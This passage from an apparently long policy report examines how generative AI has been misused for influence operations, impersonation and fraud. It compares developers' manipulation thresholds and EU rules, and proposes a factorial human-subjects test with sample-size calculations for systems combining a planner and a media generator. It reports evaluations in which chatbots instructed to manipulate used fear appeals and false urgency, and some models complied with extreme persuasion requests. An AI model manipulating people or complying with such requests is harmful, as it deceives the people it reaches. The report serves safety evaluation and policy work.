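Publishing more didn't guarantee more reach. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified got little response. The Iranians placed almost 100 articles and reached Category 4 because the outlets that ran them already had readers. One had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

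The Bangladeshi operation came closest to using a reasoning-augmented generator. One person wrote a program that prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. The images probably came from another company's model, since Claude couldn't generate them. The operator then turned the material into audio and video, and a second program uploaded videos to YouTube on a schedule. Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms but no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. Because the first program worked in fixed batches, the system was much simpler than a planner with a critic loop.

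Other operators have combined tools from different companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that used other companies' AI to make videos for YouTube. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

The two operations in the table that clearly combined planning with synthetic media had less reach than three that relied on news outlets, a radio station or human staff. This suggests that distribution is still a bottleneck, and that forecasts based only on the quality of generated media would predict an operation's reach poorly. However, seven selected cases can't rule out that combining planning with synthetic media helps.

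### Deceiving one person at a time

Impersonation can be serious without a large audience. The Iranian opposition network had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation as a whole reached only Category 2, but the scale measures how widely influence spreads and doesn't account for the effect on the people deceived.

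A Russian espionage group used AI to automate much of its phishing. AI registered the domains, set up the fake pages, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them, while the human operator mainly adjusted the instructions. One of the group's campaigns stole mail records from at least eight organisations. A criminal could use similar steps to steal money.

The cases in Anthropic's report also include a network of fake dating apps that criminals set up to defraud users. A fraud forecaster would need to know how many victims such schemes have, how much each loses and how those numbers change over time, which counts of closed accounts don't show.

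Fraud could become serious before propaganda does, because a caller imitating a relative has to convince only one person, whereas someone running a fake news site has to win an audience. This is an inference from how the two kinds of misuse work, since these reports don't compare their timing.

### The cases nobody reports

Company reports include only misuse that the company noticed, investigated and chose to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer won't appear in such a report unless they also use a company's service.

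Trends in published counts of misuse operations are hard to interpret because the share that a company catches can change. Suppose a company finds 20 operations one year and 30 the next. The true number might have risen from 100 to 150 while the company caught 20% both times, or it might have stayed at 100 while the company went from catching 20% to catching 30%.

Low reach is ambiguous too. Anthropic often sees an operation while the operators are still producing material, and it closed several before they could build an audience. These cases count as low reach, but nobody knows how far they would have spread. Operations that avoid detection may reach more people, and they are missing from the record.

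Some errors exaggerate the harm instead. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking the operators' reports at face value. The Malaysian platform that Anthropic shut down recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but the numbers came from the platform's own dashboard.

None of the influence operations or scams in Anthropic's report used the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The report is therefore evidence about what people did with weaker models, and it doesn't rule out a change in misuse once abilities comparable to those of Fable and Mythos become widely available.

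### Predictable kinds, uncertain dates

The kinds of misuse are probably predictable. Sexual abuse, fraud and propaganda existed before AI, and people have adapted each new generation of tools to them. Kamachee and colleagues used the history of image models to identify the features of video models that make abuse likely.

Broad predictions are hard to get wrong. "Someone will use this generator for fraud" is almost certain to be true, but a bank can't use it to work out how much money its customers will lose or which product criminals will use. A more useful prediction would be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as that a model with open weights and no effective filter that can generate realistic people will lead to widespread sexual deepfakes within a year.

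Conditional predictions of this kind can be roughly right even about timing. Communities devoted to non-consensual images formed within months of Stable Diffusion's release, and the flood of images from Grok took only days. It is harder to predict when a company will release such a product, what safeguards it will have and what others will build on it. For influence operations, even the conditional prediction is weak, because a capable generator does not give its user an audience.

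A developer is in a better position than an outside forecaster because it controls its own release date. It only needs to know whether releasing its product now would make misuse serious, not the year that misuse will become serious. A bank or a town clinic has no such control, and may have to prepare its defences before anyone can predict when they will be needed.

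## Which thresholds exist, and do they cover combined systems?

Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, OpenAI removed its threshold for persuasion in 2025, and Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for either. European law bans some manipulation and requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of manipulation. The European rules come closest to covering a video that one person makes with AI and another person watches.

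| Rule | What it measures | What it applies to | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Whether a model could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | Google's most capable general models | Tighter security, and a reviewed case for safety before release |
| OpenAI's "High" level | Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and AI self-improvement | OpenAI's models, including image models | Added safeguards |
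| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | Whether manipulation or deception causes significant harm, or probably will | Any AI system in the EU | A ban, with fines |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation | The most capable general models of developers that signed | Safeguards, until the risk is back within limits the developer has set |

### Google's level is about conversations

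*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced the manipulation level, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps it. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would probably cause additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is new.

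The change also has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model". A father who takes a call from an AI agent using his daughter's voice is interacting with a model, even if he doesn't know it. Someone who watches a fake video of a patient collapsing at the town clinic isn't, because the video was generated before they saw it. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, likewise says the level concerns "direct human-AI interactions".

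The framework describes the wider risk more loosely, as the misuse of manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. Fabricated videos would fit that description, but the level triggers the safeguards, and its definition doesn't mention media made for other people.

The framework applies to general models whose reasoning and agentic abilities are close to or beyond those of Google's other models. Gemini, used as a planner, clearly qualifies. A specialised video generator such as Veo probably doesn't, so a test would include it only as a tool that Gemini uses. The framework allows such a test, because Google's testers try to add the software and computing power that people are likely to use with the model.

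Timing is a bigger problem for combined systems. Google tests a new frontier model before its first outside release, and tests later versions if they have gained important new abilities. Suppose Gemini stays the same while another company releases a much better video generator, and users connect the two. The combination could be far more capable, but there would be no new version of Gemini to prompt a test. Google also monitors its models after release, which might reveal the change once people had started to misuse the combination.

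If a model reaches the level, Google has to write a safety case, which is an argument, open to checking by others, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before the model goes to outside users. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, including by insiders and well-resourced criminals.

When Google judges the remaining risk, it can consider whether another company's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, since releasing its own would then add little danger. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and open video generators with few safeguards already exist.

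*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the stronger security but criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### What Google found when it tested Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation level. In a study of 610 people in the UK, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and had a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured how much people's opinions changed, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

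Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures, but it wasn't significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results also fell well short of the alert threshold, which Google sets a little below the level itself as an early warning.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement from one model to the other. Even if 421 people had talked with each model and about half had signed the petition, the margin of error on the difference in signing rates would be about 7 percentage points.

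Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was instructed to persuade. This had little effect on the decision, because Google bases the level mainly on whether people change their beliefs and behaviour, and it saw no sign that the extra manipulation worked.

The level also doesn't depend on whether a model refuses harmful requests, although two equally persuasive models can pose very different risks if only one of them refuses to write propaganda. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for persuasion in its tests, which covered topics such as radicalisation, while the newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. By contrast, outside testers working with Google sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism,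 threats to democracy and similar topics, and found few overtly harmful responses. Different prompts and definitions of harm may explain the disagreement.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. However, its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections only on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

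Other developers assess manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it beside weapons and cyberattacks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory placed most of the models it tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, the middle of three zones, which calls for stronger safeguards. Google and the Shanghai laboratory tested different models in different ways, but they probably also disagree about how much influence is acceptable.

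### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The persuasion category covered static content as well as conversation, so it would have included a fabricated video. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a review on the forum LessWrong, predicted that "crucial problems" would arise from persuasion or autonomy. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion by text and a low risk by voice.

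OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. Under the new version of its framework, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI chose to handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, such as those that exposed the Russian and Iranian false fronts.

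Thinking mode for images arrived a year later, so OpenAI never rated it under the old persuasion threshold.

Anthropic's position is similar. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left them out because it thought the capability wasn't well enough understood. Version 3, from February 2026, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anthropic bans influence operations in its usage rules and enforces the ban by closing accounts.

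A company's rules can't cover the parts of a combined system that other companies control. In the Bangladeshi fake news operation, for example, Anthropic could close the Claude account but had no control over the image generator, which probably belonged to another company. Testing Claude alone would also have missed any harm the pictures added.

### An exam answered in a picture

OpenAI applies its framework to image models, but its method changed between April and September 2026. For Images 2.0, it relied on a bioweapons expert's judgement of infographics. It ruled out the other two categories without testing, reasoning that an image model can't write and run code in a way that would scale up cyberattacks or let AI improve itself.

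For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested cybersecurity as well as biology, using questions it had developed for language models. The image model had to draw a picture containing its working and final answer, and only the answer counted. Neither of the two new models reached the High level in either subject. OpenAI again ruled out self-improvement because image models can't run code.

The expert judged whether a picture would be useful to someone with bad intentions, while the exam tests whether the image model can solve a problem by itself. A model could fail every exam question and still draw an excellent diagram of a dangerous procedure if someone else supplied the content.

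An outside agent can supply that content by doing the research, working out the answer and sending the image model a finished description to draw. The image model's own exam score is then a poor guide to the resulting picture. The argument about code also fails here, because an agent can run code even if its image generator can't. Neither of OpenAI's assessments covers this arrangement.

The gap may be less serious than it looks for biology and cyberattacks, because most of the danger would come from the agent, which could give the same help in text, and major developers test their language models for these risks. OpenAI's safety monitor also checks the finished picture for dangerous biology, regardless of who wrote the prompt. In the company's test on 772 images, the monitor performed about as well as its text equivalent.

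OpenAI has no persuasion threshold for either its language model or its image model. It relies on its content policy and filters to handle deepfakes, and these can block a forbidden picture but don't measure how much more persuasive a planned campaign would be.

### European law covers more, but less precisely

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

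The ban applies to systems as well as their effects on individuals and groups, so a planner and a generator inside one product count together. It sets no minimum level of capability. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice to scam someone, which is close to the case of the father and the bail money.

Article 5 is harder to apply to a fake video if a person makes it with AI and then posts it themselves. A court would have to decide whether the AI system used the deceptive technique or only helped a person use it. The harm must also be significant, so a false notice that kept a few visitors away from the clinic might not qualify, but one that kept hundreds of vulnerable patients from being vaccinated probably would.

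The Act's rules for general-purpose models work more like the companies' own thresholds. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks that could affect society as a whole. The voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories must always assess harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The definition particularly includes conversations with several turns but isn't limited to them. A planner that produced thousands of tailored videos for other people to watch would therefore fit the definition, although it would fall outside Google's level.

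However, the Code sets no numerical threshold. Each developer defines its own risk levels and decides what it will accept, so two companies could both comply while using very different thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which requires them to assess manipulation even though their main frameworks have no threshold for it. Both have published separate frameworks to meet their European obligations and those under SB-53, a Californian law. According to the GovAI review, this separation is unnecessary.

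The Act also presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The largest language models easily exceed this threshold, but a separate media generator may not, in which case the systemic-risk rules would cover the combined system only through its planner. Someone who joined two smaller open models might avoid these rules, though Article 5 would still apply to the combined system.

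Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, it could use these powers to examine a planner together with a generator, even if the developer tested only the planner.

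### Should persuasion have a threshold at all?

One reason to leave persuasion out is that its known effects are much smaller than those of a biological attack. The shifts in opinion measured so far mostly fade within months, and it would be hard to show that they could kill thousands of people. Google has a threshold for manipulation but recommends less costly security for it than for some other risks, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

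Persuasive ability is also hard to reduce to a single level. King reports that in Google's wider experiments, success in one area didn't predict success in another, and AI was least effective at harmful manipulation on health topics. A model could therefore be below the threshold for medical advice and above it for investments. A limit on the ability would restrict good uses too, since a planner that makes honest vaccination posters more convincing could do the same for dishonest ones.

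These are good reasons not to copy the thresholds for weapons, but they don't justify leaving persuasion out of testing before release. Usage rules and investigations mostly work after misuse has started, and they work worst for open models, whose users have no accounts to close. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible doesn't clearly exclude persuasion either. A false report about a polling station on the morning of an election can do damage before anyone corrects it, and the election probably won't be held again.

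The small average effects come almost entirely from studies of political persuasion in text, so they are weak evidence about fraud. They also don't show how much a planner adds to a video generator. If nobody has to measure that before release, developers may first learn it from actual misuse.

A lower threshold would fit this evidence better. Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced "tracked" levels, which prompt proportionate safeguards when harm could be significant but not severe. Google created one for weapons and another for models that could evade human oversight, but none for manipulation. A tracked level for manipulation could cover media made for other people. A developer could apply it whenever a planner gains access to a new generator, without having to show that the combination might cause a catastrophe.

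## How should misuse tests cover a generator combined with a reasoning agent?

A misuse test should show people what a planner and a media generator produce together, then compare it with what each produces alone. The most developed test with human participants so far covers only a chatbot, but much of its method would also work for pictures and video.

### What Google DeepMind tested

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

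Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how they would divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The second talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The third read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by investing part of a bonus.

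| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot not told to manipulate | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three rows include only people who started on the opposite side. The chatbots were clearly better than the cards at changing minds about policy and finance, but finance was the only topic where they significantly increased the share of people who committed money.

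In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't, but it changed about the same number of minds either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and blaming a group of people with more. Since how often a model uses manipulative techniques doesn't reliably predict whether it will succeed, a test has to measure both.

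The results also depended on the cards. Among people who already leaned toward the chatbot's side, the manipulative chatbot substantially strengthened the views of 49% in finance and 59% in health. The cards did the same for 17% in finance and 58% in health, so the chatbot had a large advantage over the cards in finance and almost none in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked better because they looked like reviews from ordinary people. A misuse test with a weak control can make a system look more dangerous than it is.

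### What changes with pictures and video

The study didn't cover AI as a tool for making deceptive content, and King reports that Google plans to study audio, video and images next. The person who uses a video generator is usually not the person deceived by its videos, so a test needs one stage in which someone makes the videos and another in which other people watch them.

Counting manipulative techniques would also be harder. A video of a patient collapsing after an injection appeals to fear even if nobody in it speaks. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find the techniques in text. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Researchers would have to check its accuracy again for pictures and sound.

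Participants also knew that they were talking to an AI. People who watch a fabricated video may not know that AI made it, so the test has to measure whether they can tell.

### Naming the system and the harm

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even if each model seems safe by itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing the assembled system in the form people will use.

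The testers should first record which versions of the planner and generator that system uses, which search tools and filters it includes, and how many rounds of criticism it runs. An update to any of these halfway through testing could change the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model versions for the whole study.

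The harm should be just as specific. The test could examine how well the system helps someone keep people away from a town clinic's vaccination day. Testers would then know whom to recruit, what the videos should argue and what to measure. A test of "manipulation" in general would be hard to interpret, since Google's results differed so much between finance and health.

Testers should run the system with its safeguards on to measure what an ordinary user can get, and with them off to measure what the system can do if someone gets around the filters or rebuilds it from open models.

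### Crossing planners with generators

The core of the test is a factorial design that pairs every planner with every generator. Three levels of planning and two generators give six kinds of video. Four more groups serve as controls.

| Planner | Text only | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain notice | Video | Video |
| Weak | – | Video | Video |
| Strong | Planned article | Video | Video |

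The other two control groups watch a video made by a person without AI and a video about something unrelated.

In the condition without a planner, the generator should receive a one-sentence request exactly as a user might type it. The CogenPVG experiment had no such condition. Testing a weak planner as well helps show whether persuasion rises gradually as planning improves or mostly at one step.

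The planned article presents the strong planner's argument without pictures. If the article works as well as the generated video, the generator adds little to the harm. Comparing the generated video with the human-made one measures how much the system adds to what people could already do, so the human maker should have the same time and money as the AI system's user. The group that watches the unrelated video is the baseline for all the other groups.

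### Budgets and drafts

A planner that makes twenty drafts and keeps the best has an unfair advantage over a generator that makes one. Testers should give every group the same number of drafts and choose among them by the same rule. Picking the most convincing videos by hand would add a human critic to the system.

Giving each group the same number of drafts measures what planning adds to each video, but it doesn't account for cost. At CogenPVG's prices, $9 would buy four fully planned videos or ten from the stripped version, and someone with a fixed budget might do better with the ten simpler ones. A second comparison should measure what people get for their money by giving each group the same budget and letting it make as many drafts as it can afford.

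Testers also have to try as hard as a real misuser would, because a careless prompt could make a dangerous system look harmless. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers large-scale risks, requires developers' tests to match the skill of likely misusers and the tools people are expected to connect to the model.

### Belief, behaviour and recognition

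Google's method of measuring belief would work here with few changes. Viewers could rate from 0 to 100 how safe the vaccination day is, watch the video, and rate it again. To measure behaviour, the testers could offer viewers a real choice, such as booking an appointment or giving up part of a bonus for more information.

Recognition covers two judgements, whether AI made the video and whether the video is trying to mislead. A viewer can get one right and the other wrong, for example by spotting that an honest clinic used AI but wrongly concluding that its video is trying to mislead. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests a tool that warns people about manipulation by chatbots, measures recognition by having participants flag messages that seem manipulative, and separately measures behaviour by counting how often participants choose the option the AI favours.

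*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) notes that people overestimate their ability to recognise fakes, so a test should measure that ability and not only ask viewers to rate it. The paper also points out that most studies test only the first time someone sees a fake, so some viewers should come back for a second session. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) describes earlier work in which people did little better than chance under conditions like those online. The test should include real videos, since otherwise a viewer who calls everything fake would get a perfect score.

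Testers should wait until the end to ask viewers whether a video is fake, because the question could make them suspicious and change their other answers. Testers also shouldn't assume that a video is harmless if viewers recognise it as fake, since some political deepfakes did damage even when people doubted them.

### How many viewers?

Suppose videos from the old generator without a planner lower people's willingness to attend by 2 points on a 100-point scale. The new generator alone lowers it by 3, the strong planner with the old generator by 5, and the strong planner with the new generator by 8. The interaction effect is

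8 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 2 points

The number of viewers needed to detect this depends on the residual spread, which is how much people's final answers vary after accounting for their first answers and the video they saw. If the spread is σ and each group has n viewers, each group's average has a standard error of σ/√n. The interaction combines four of these averages, so its standard error is twice as large, or 2σ/√n.

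To have 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that exists, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For a 2-point interaction, this gives

2 = 2.8 × 2σ/√n, so n = (2.8σ)²

With a spread of 12 points, the test needs about 1,130 viewers per group. With a spread of 25, it needs about 4,900.

The planner's main effect is much easier to detect than its interaction with the generator. In the example, the planner adds 3 points with the old generator and 5 with the new one. The main effect is the average of these two differences, or 4 points, and the interaction is the gap between them, or 2 points. Averaging two uncertain numbers cancels some of their errors, but subtracting one from the other does not, so the interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting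 an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large main effect.

| What the test has to detect | Viewers per group, spread of 12 | Viewers per group, spread of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A 2-point main effect | 280 | 1,230 |
| A 2-point interaction | 1,130 | 4,900 |
| A 2-point interaction, with a stricter standard of proof | 1,920 | 8,320 |
| A 1-point interaction | 4,520 | 19,600 |

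*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard than usual for new claims. Under it, a result counts only if chance alone would produce one at least that large in fewer than 1 in 200 tests, instead of the usual 1 in 20.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman gets the figure of 16 by assuming that a typical interaction is half as large as a main effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. If it does detect one, its estimate will on average be more than three times the true size. A small study could therefore miss a dangerous combination or greatly exaggerate its effect.

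Testers can also go wrong by checking each generator separately. They might find that the planner's 5-point gain with the new generator is statistically significant and its 3-point gain with the old one isn't, then conclude that the planner and the new generator amplify each other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes this as a common mistake. That conclusion requires testing the difference between the two gains directly.

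A spread of 12 is probably optimistic for a fabricated event. If answers on the 100-point scale vary by 30 points, a spread of 12 would require a correlation of about 0.92 between first and final answers. That correlation may be realistic for long-held political opinions, but people have no settled view about whether a patient collapsed yesterday. A correlation of 0.55 would leave a spread of 25.

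Measuring behaviour requires even more viewers when the outcome is yes or no. If about half of people book an appointment, detecting a 5-percentage-point interaction in the booking rate requires about 3,140 viewers per group.

Ten groups of 1,130 add up to 11,300 people, slightly more than in Google's study. Ten groups of 4,900 add up to 49,000, fewer than the 76,977 in the 2025 experiments on political persuasion. Tests of whether AI helps people with weapons-related tasks have been far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with 8, 30 and 57 participants. In the 57-person study, AI made novices about four times as accurate, an effect large enough to show up in a small group.

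### How many videos?

The test also needs many different videos. If all 1,130 viewers in a group watched the same one, the testers couldn't tell whether the planner was good or had made one effective video by chance.

Suppose the true effects of videos from the same system have a standard deviation of 2 points. With only ten videos per group, differences between individual videos could hide a 2-point interaction, so no number of viewers would give the test 80% power to detect it. With 100 videos per group, about 1,640 viewers would be enough. Generating 100 videos would cost only $221 at CogenPVG's price. Using the same 100 requests in every group would further increase power by cancelling out differences between topics.

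### Too many combinations

A developer may have far more than six systems to consider. For example, four planners, five generators, three voices, three search tools and a critic loop that can be on or off can be combined in 360 ways.

Software testers have a similar problem. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that one or two factors trigger most software failures, so testers can find most faults without testing every combination. In this example, 20 well-chosen systems would include every pair of components. For stronger assurance, NIST recommends covering every combination of four to six factors. It says that in multiple studies, this found all the faults that exhaustive testing found.

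This method suits automated checks, such as testing whether a filter fails when a particular planner writes the prompts. It is less suitable for measuring persuasion, which requires estimating the size of an effect.

Automated checks also raise false alarms. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined pairs of individually safe add-on skills for AI agents. An automatic scanner flagged many pairs as dangerous together, but a closer review found that only about 18% of those were real risks. A developer should therefore have people check the flagged combinations before paying thousands of viewers to test them.

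The human test can then focus on the combination that did best in screening and the best one built entirely from open models, which no company can withdraw. Choosing the best planner and the best generator separately could miss the best combination, because a planner can reverse the ranking of two generators, as it did in the experiments on ads.

### When a stronger planner appears

A new planner can make old test results obsolete even if the generator hasn't changed. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers must update their risk reports if a model's abilities change materially, for example because it gains tools or uses more computing power to answer. The same applies if people start building the model into systems in a materially different way. A developer that makes the change itself must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

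Instead of repeating the whole experiment each time, the company can first compare videos from the new combination with videos from the strongest old one. With a spread of 12 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 565 viewers per group, or 1,130 in total, a tenth as many as the full test needs. Both groups should watch at the same time, because the public may have become more suspicious of video since the last test. If the new combination is clearly more persuasive, the company can run the full design to find out why.

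### Safety margins

A result just below a threshold isn't reassuring, because the estimate is uncertain and the system may improve. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if a video lowers willingness to attend by 10 points, and the test finds that the strongest combination lowers it by 6. With 1,130 viewers per group and a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error is about 1 point, so the true effect could be 7.

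Users may then find better ways to run the system. In the experiments on text, a prompt to use facts added 2.3 points, and so did a trained critic for open models. If the test included neither method and both worked as well for video as for text, the effect could reach 11.6 points. The developer should therefore add the safeguards now, even though the measured effect is well below 10.

The European Commission's chapter requires a margin for uncertainty about later improvements, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that stop working. It doesn't set the size of the margin. A developer should choose and publish the size before seeing the results, since otherwise it could shrink the margin until the product passes.

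### After release

A test before release can't show how many people will misuse a system or which tools they will connect to it. The European Commission's chapter lists ways to find out, including channels for reporting problems, rewards for finding flaws, and monitoring of public forums. It also requires developers to give outside evaluators access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe.

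For combined systems, the most useful monitoring data may be which generators people connect to a planner and how much a finished video costs them. If users start pairing the planner with a generator the developer never tested, the developer should test that pair first. Monitoring also covers failures that take time to develop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that problems between agents can grow over many rounds of interaction, which a test with single questions and answers would miss.

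### When the parts come from different companies

Suppose one company makes the planner, another makes the video generator, and a third makes the voice generator. Each could test its own product, find it acceptable, and leave testing the combination to the others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that no EU instrument requires classifying the risks that arise when several companies' components act together.

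The Code of Practice helps a little by treating access to other AI models as a source of risk and calling for developers to cooperate with the businesses that build on their models. But it may not apply to the company that makes the voice generator.

It would be sensible for whoever combines the parts into a product to test that product. The planner's developer should also test the planner with the best widely available generators, because the planner determines the video's content. The generator's developer could test the generator with a standard planner. If users combine the parts themselves, no company is clearly responsible, so a public body such as an AI safety institute would be better placed to run the test. All these tests would still require the companies to share enough information about their products.

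### Is it worth the cost?

If each viewer costs $5 to recruit and pay, a test with 11,300 people costs about $57,000, and one with 49,000 costs $245,000. A large developer can afford either test before a major release, but a university team or a small company that publishes open models may not be able to.

Simulated viewers would be cheaper than real ones, but they behave differently. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with language models, the share of the chatbot's replies that contained manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% if the chatbot had been told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% if it hadn't. Simulations can help find combinations worth testing, but they can't replace the final test on people.

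Sharing the work would reduce the cost of these experiments. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes common infrastructure for them, run through AI safety institutes, and Google has published the materials needed to repeat its study. A shared panel of viewers and a standard set of human-made videos would also make different companies' results easier to compare.

### Is it ethical to deceive the viewers?

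Researchers can't keep real patients away from a real clinic to see whether a video works, so Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities in their study. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video that explained the deception and had to take a quiz about it.

A test with fabricated video would need more care, because a vivid false event may stay in people's memories after they learn it was fake. The testers should invent the clinic and the people in the videos, and contact viewers weeks later to check whether they still hold any false beliefs. They should also avoid publishing the most effective videos.

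Testers can use honest messages for much of the test. They can measure a planner's ability to choose an argument and a generator's ability to illustrate it with videos that encourage people to attend an event. They need made-up events only to measure deception, and they can use milder claims for that part.

### Would the results hold outside the laboratory?

Participants in Google's study weren't allowed to leave their browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. Outside the study, someone who sees a video about a local clinic can phone the clinic or ask a neighbour, which would make the effect smaller. But they might also see the video five times, from friends they trust, which would make it larger.

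Results can also vary by country. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so we may learn little about Indian viewers from a test on British ones.

The comparison between groups is probably more reliable than the size of any one effect, because every group watches under the same artificial conditions. Researchers could check this at a real clinic by randomly sending patients a plain notice, a planned notice, a generated poster or a planned poster, all with accurate information, and counting how many people in each group come. If planning and pictures amplified each other in the laboratory but not at the clinic, testers would know not to rely on the laboratory's estimate of the interaction.
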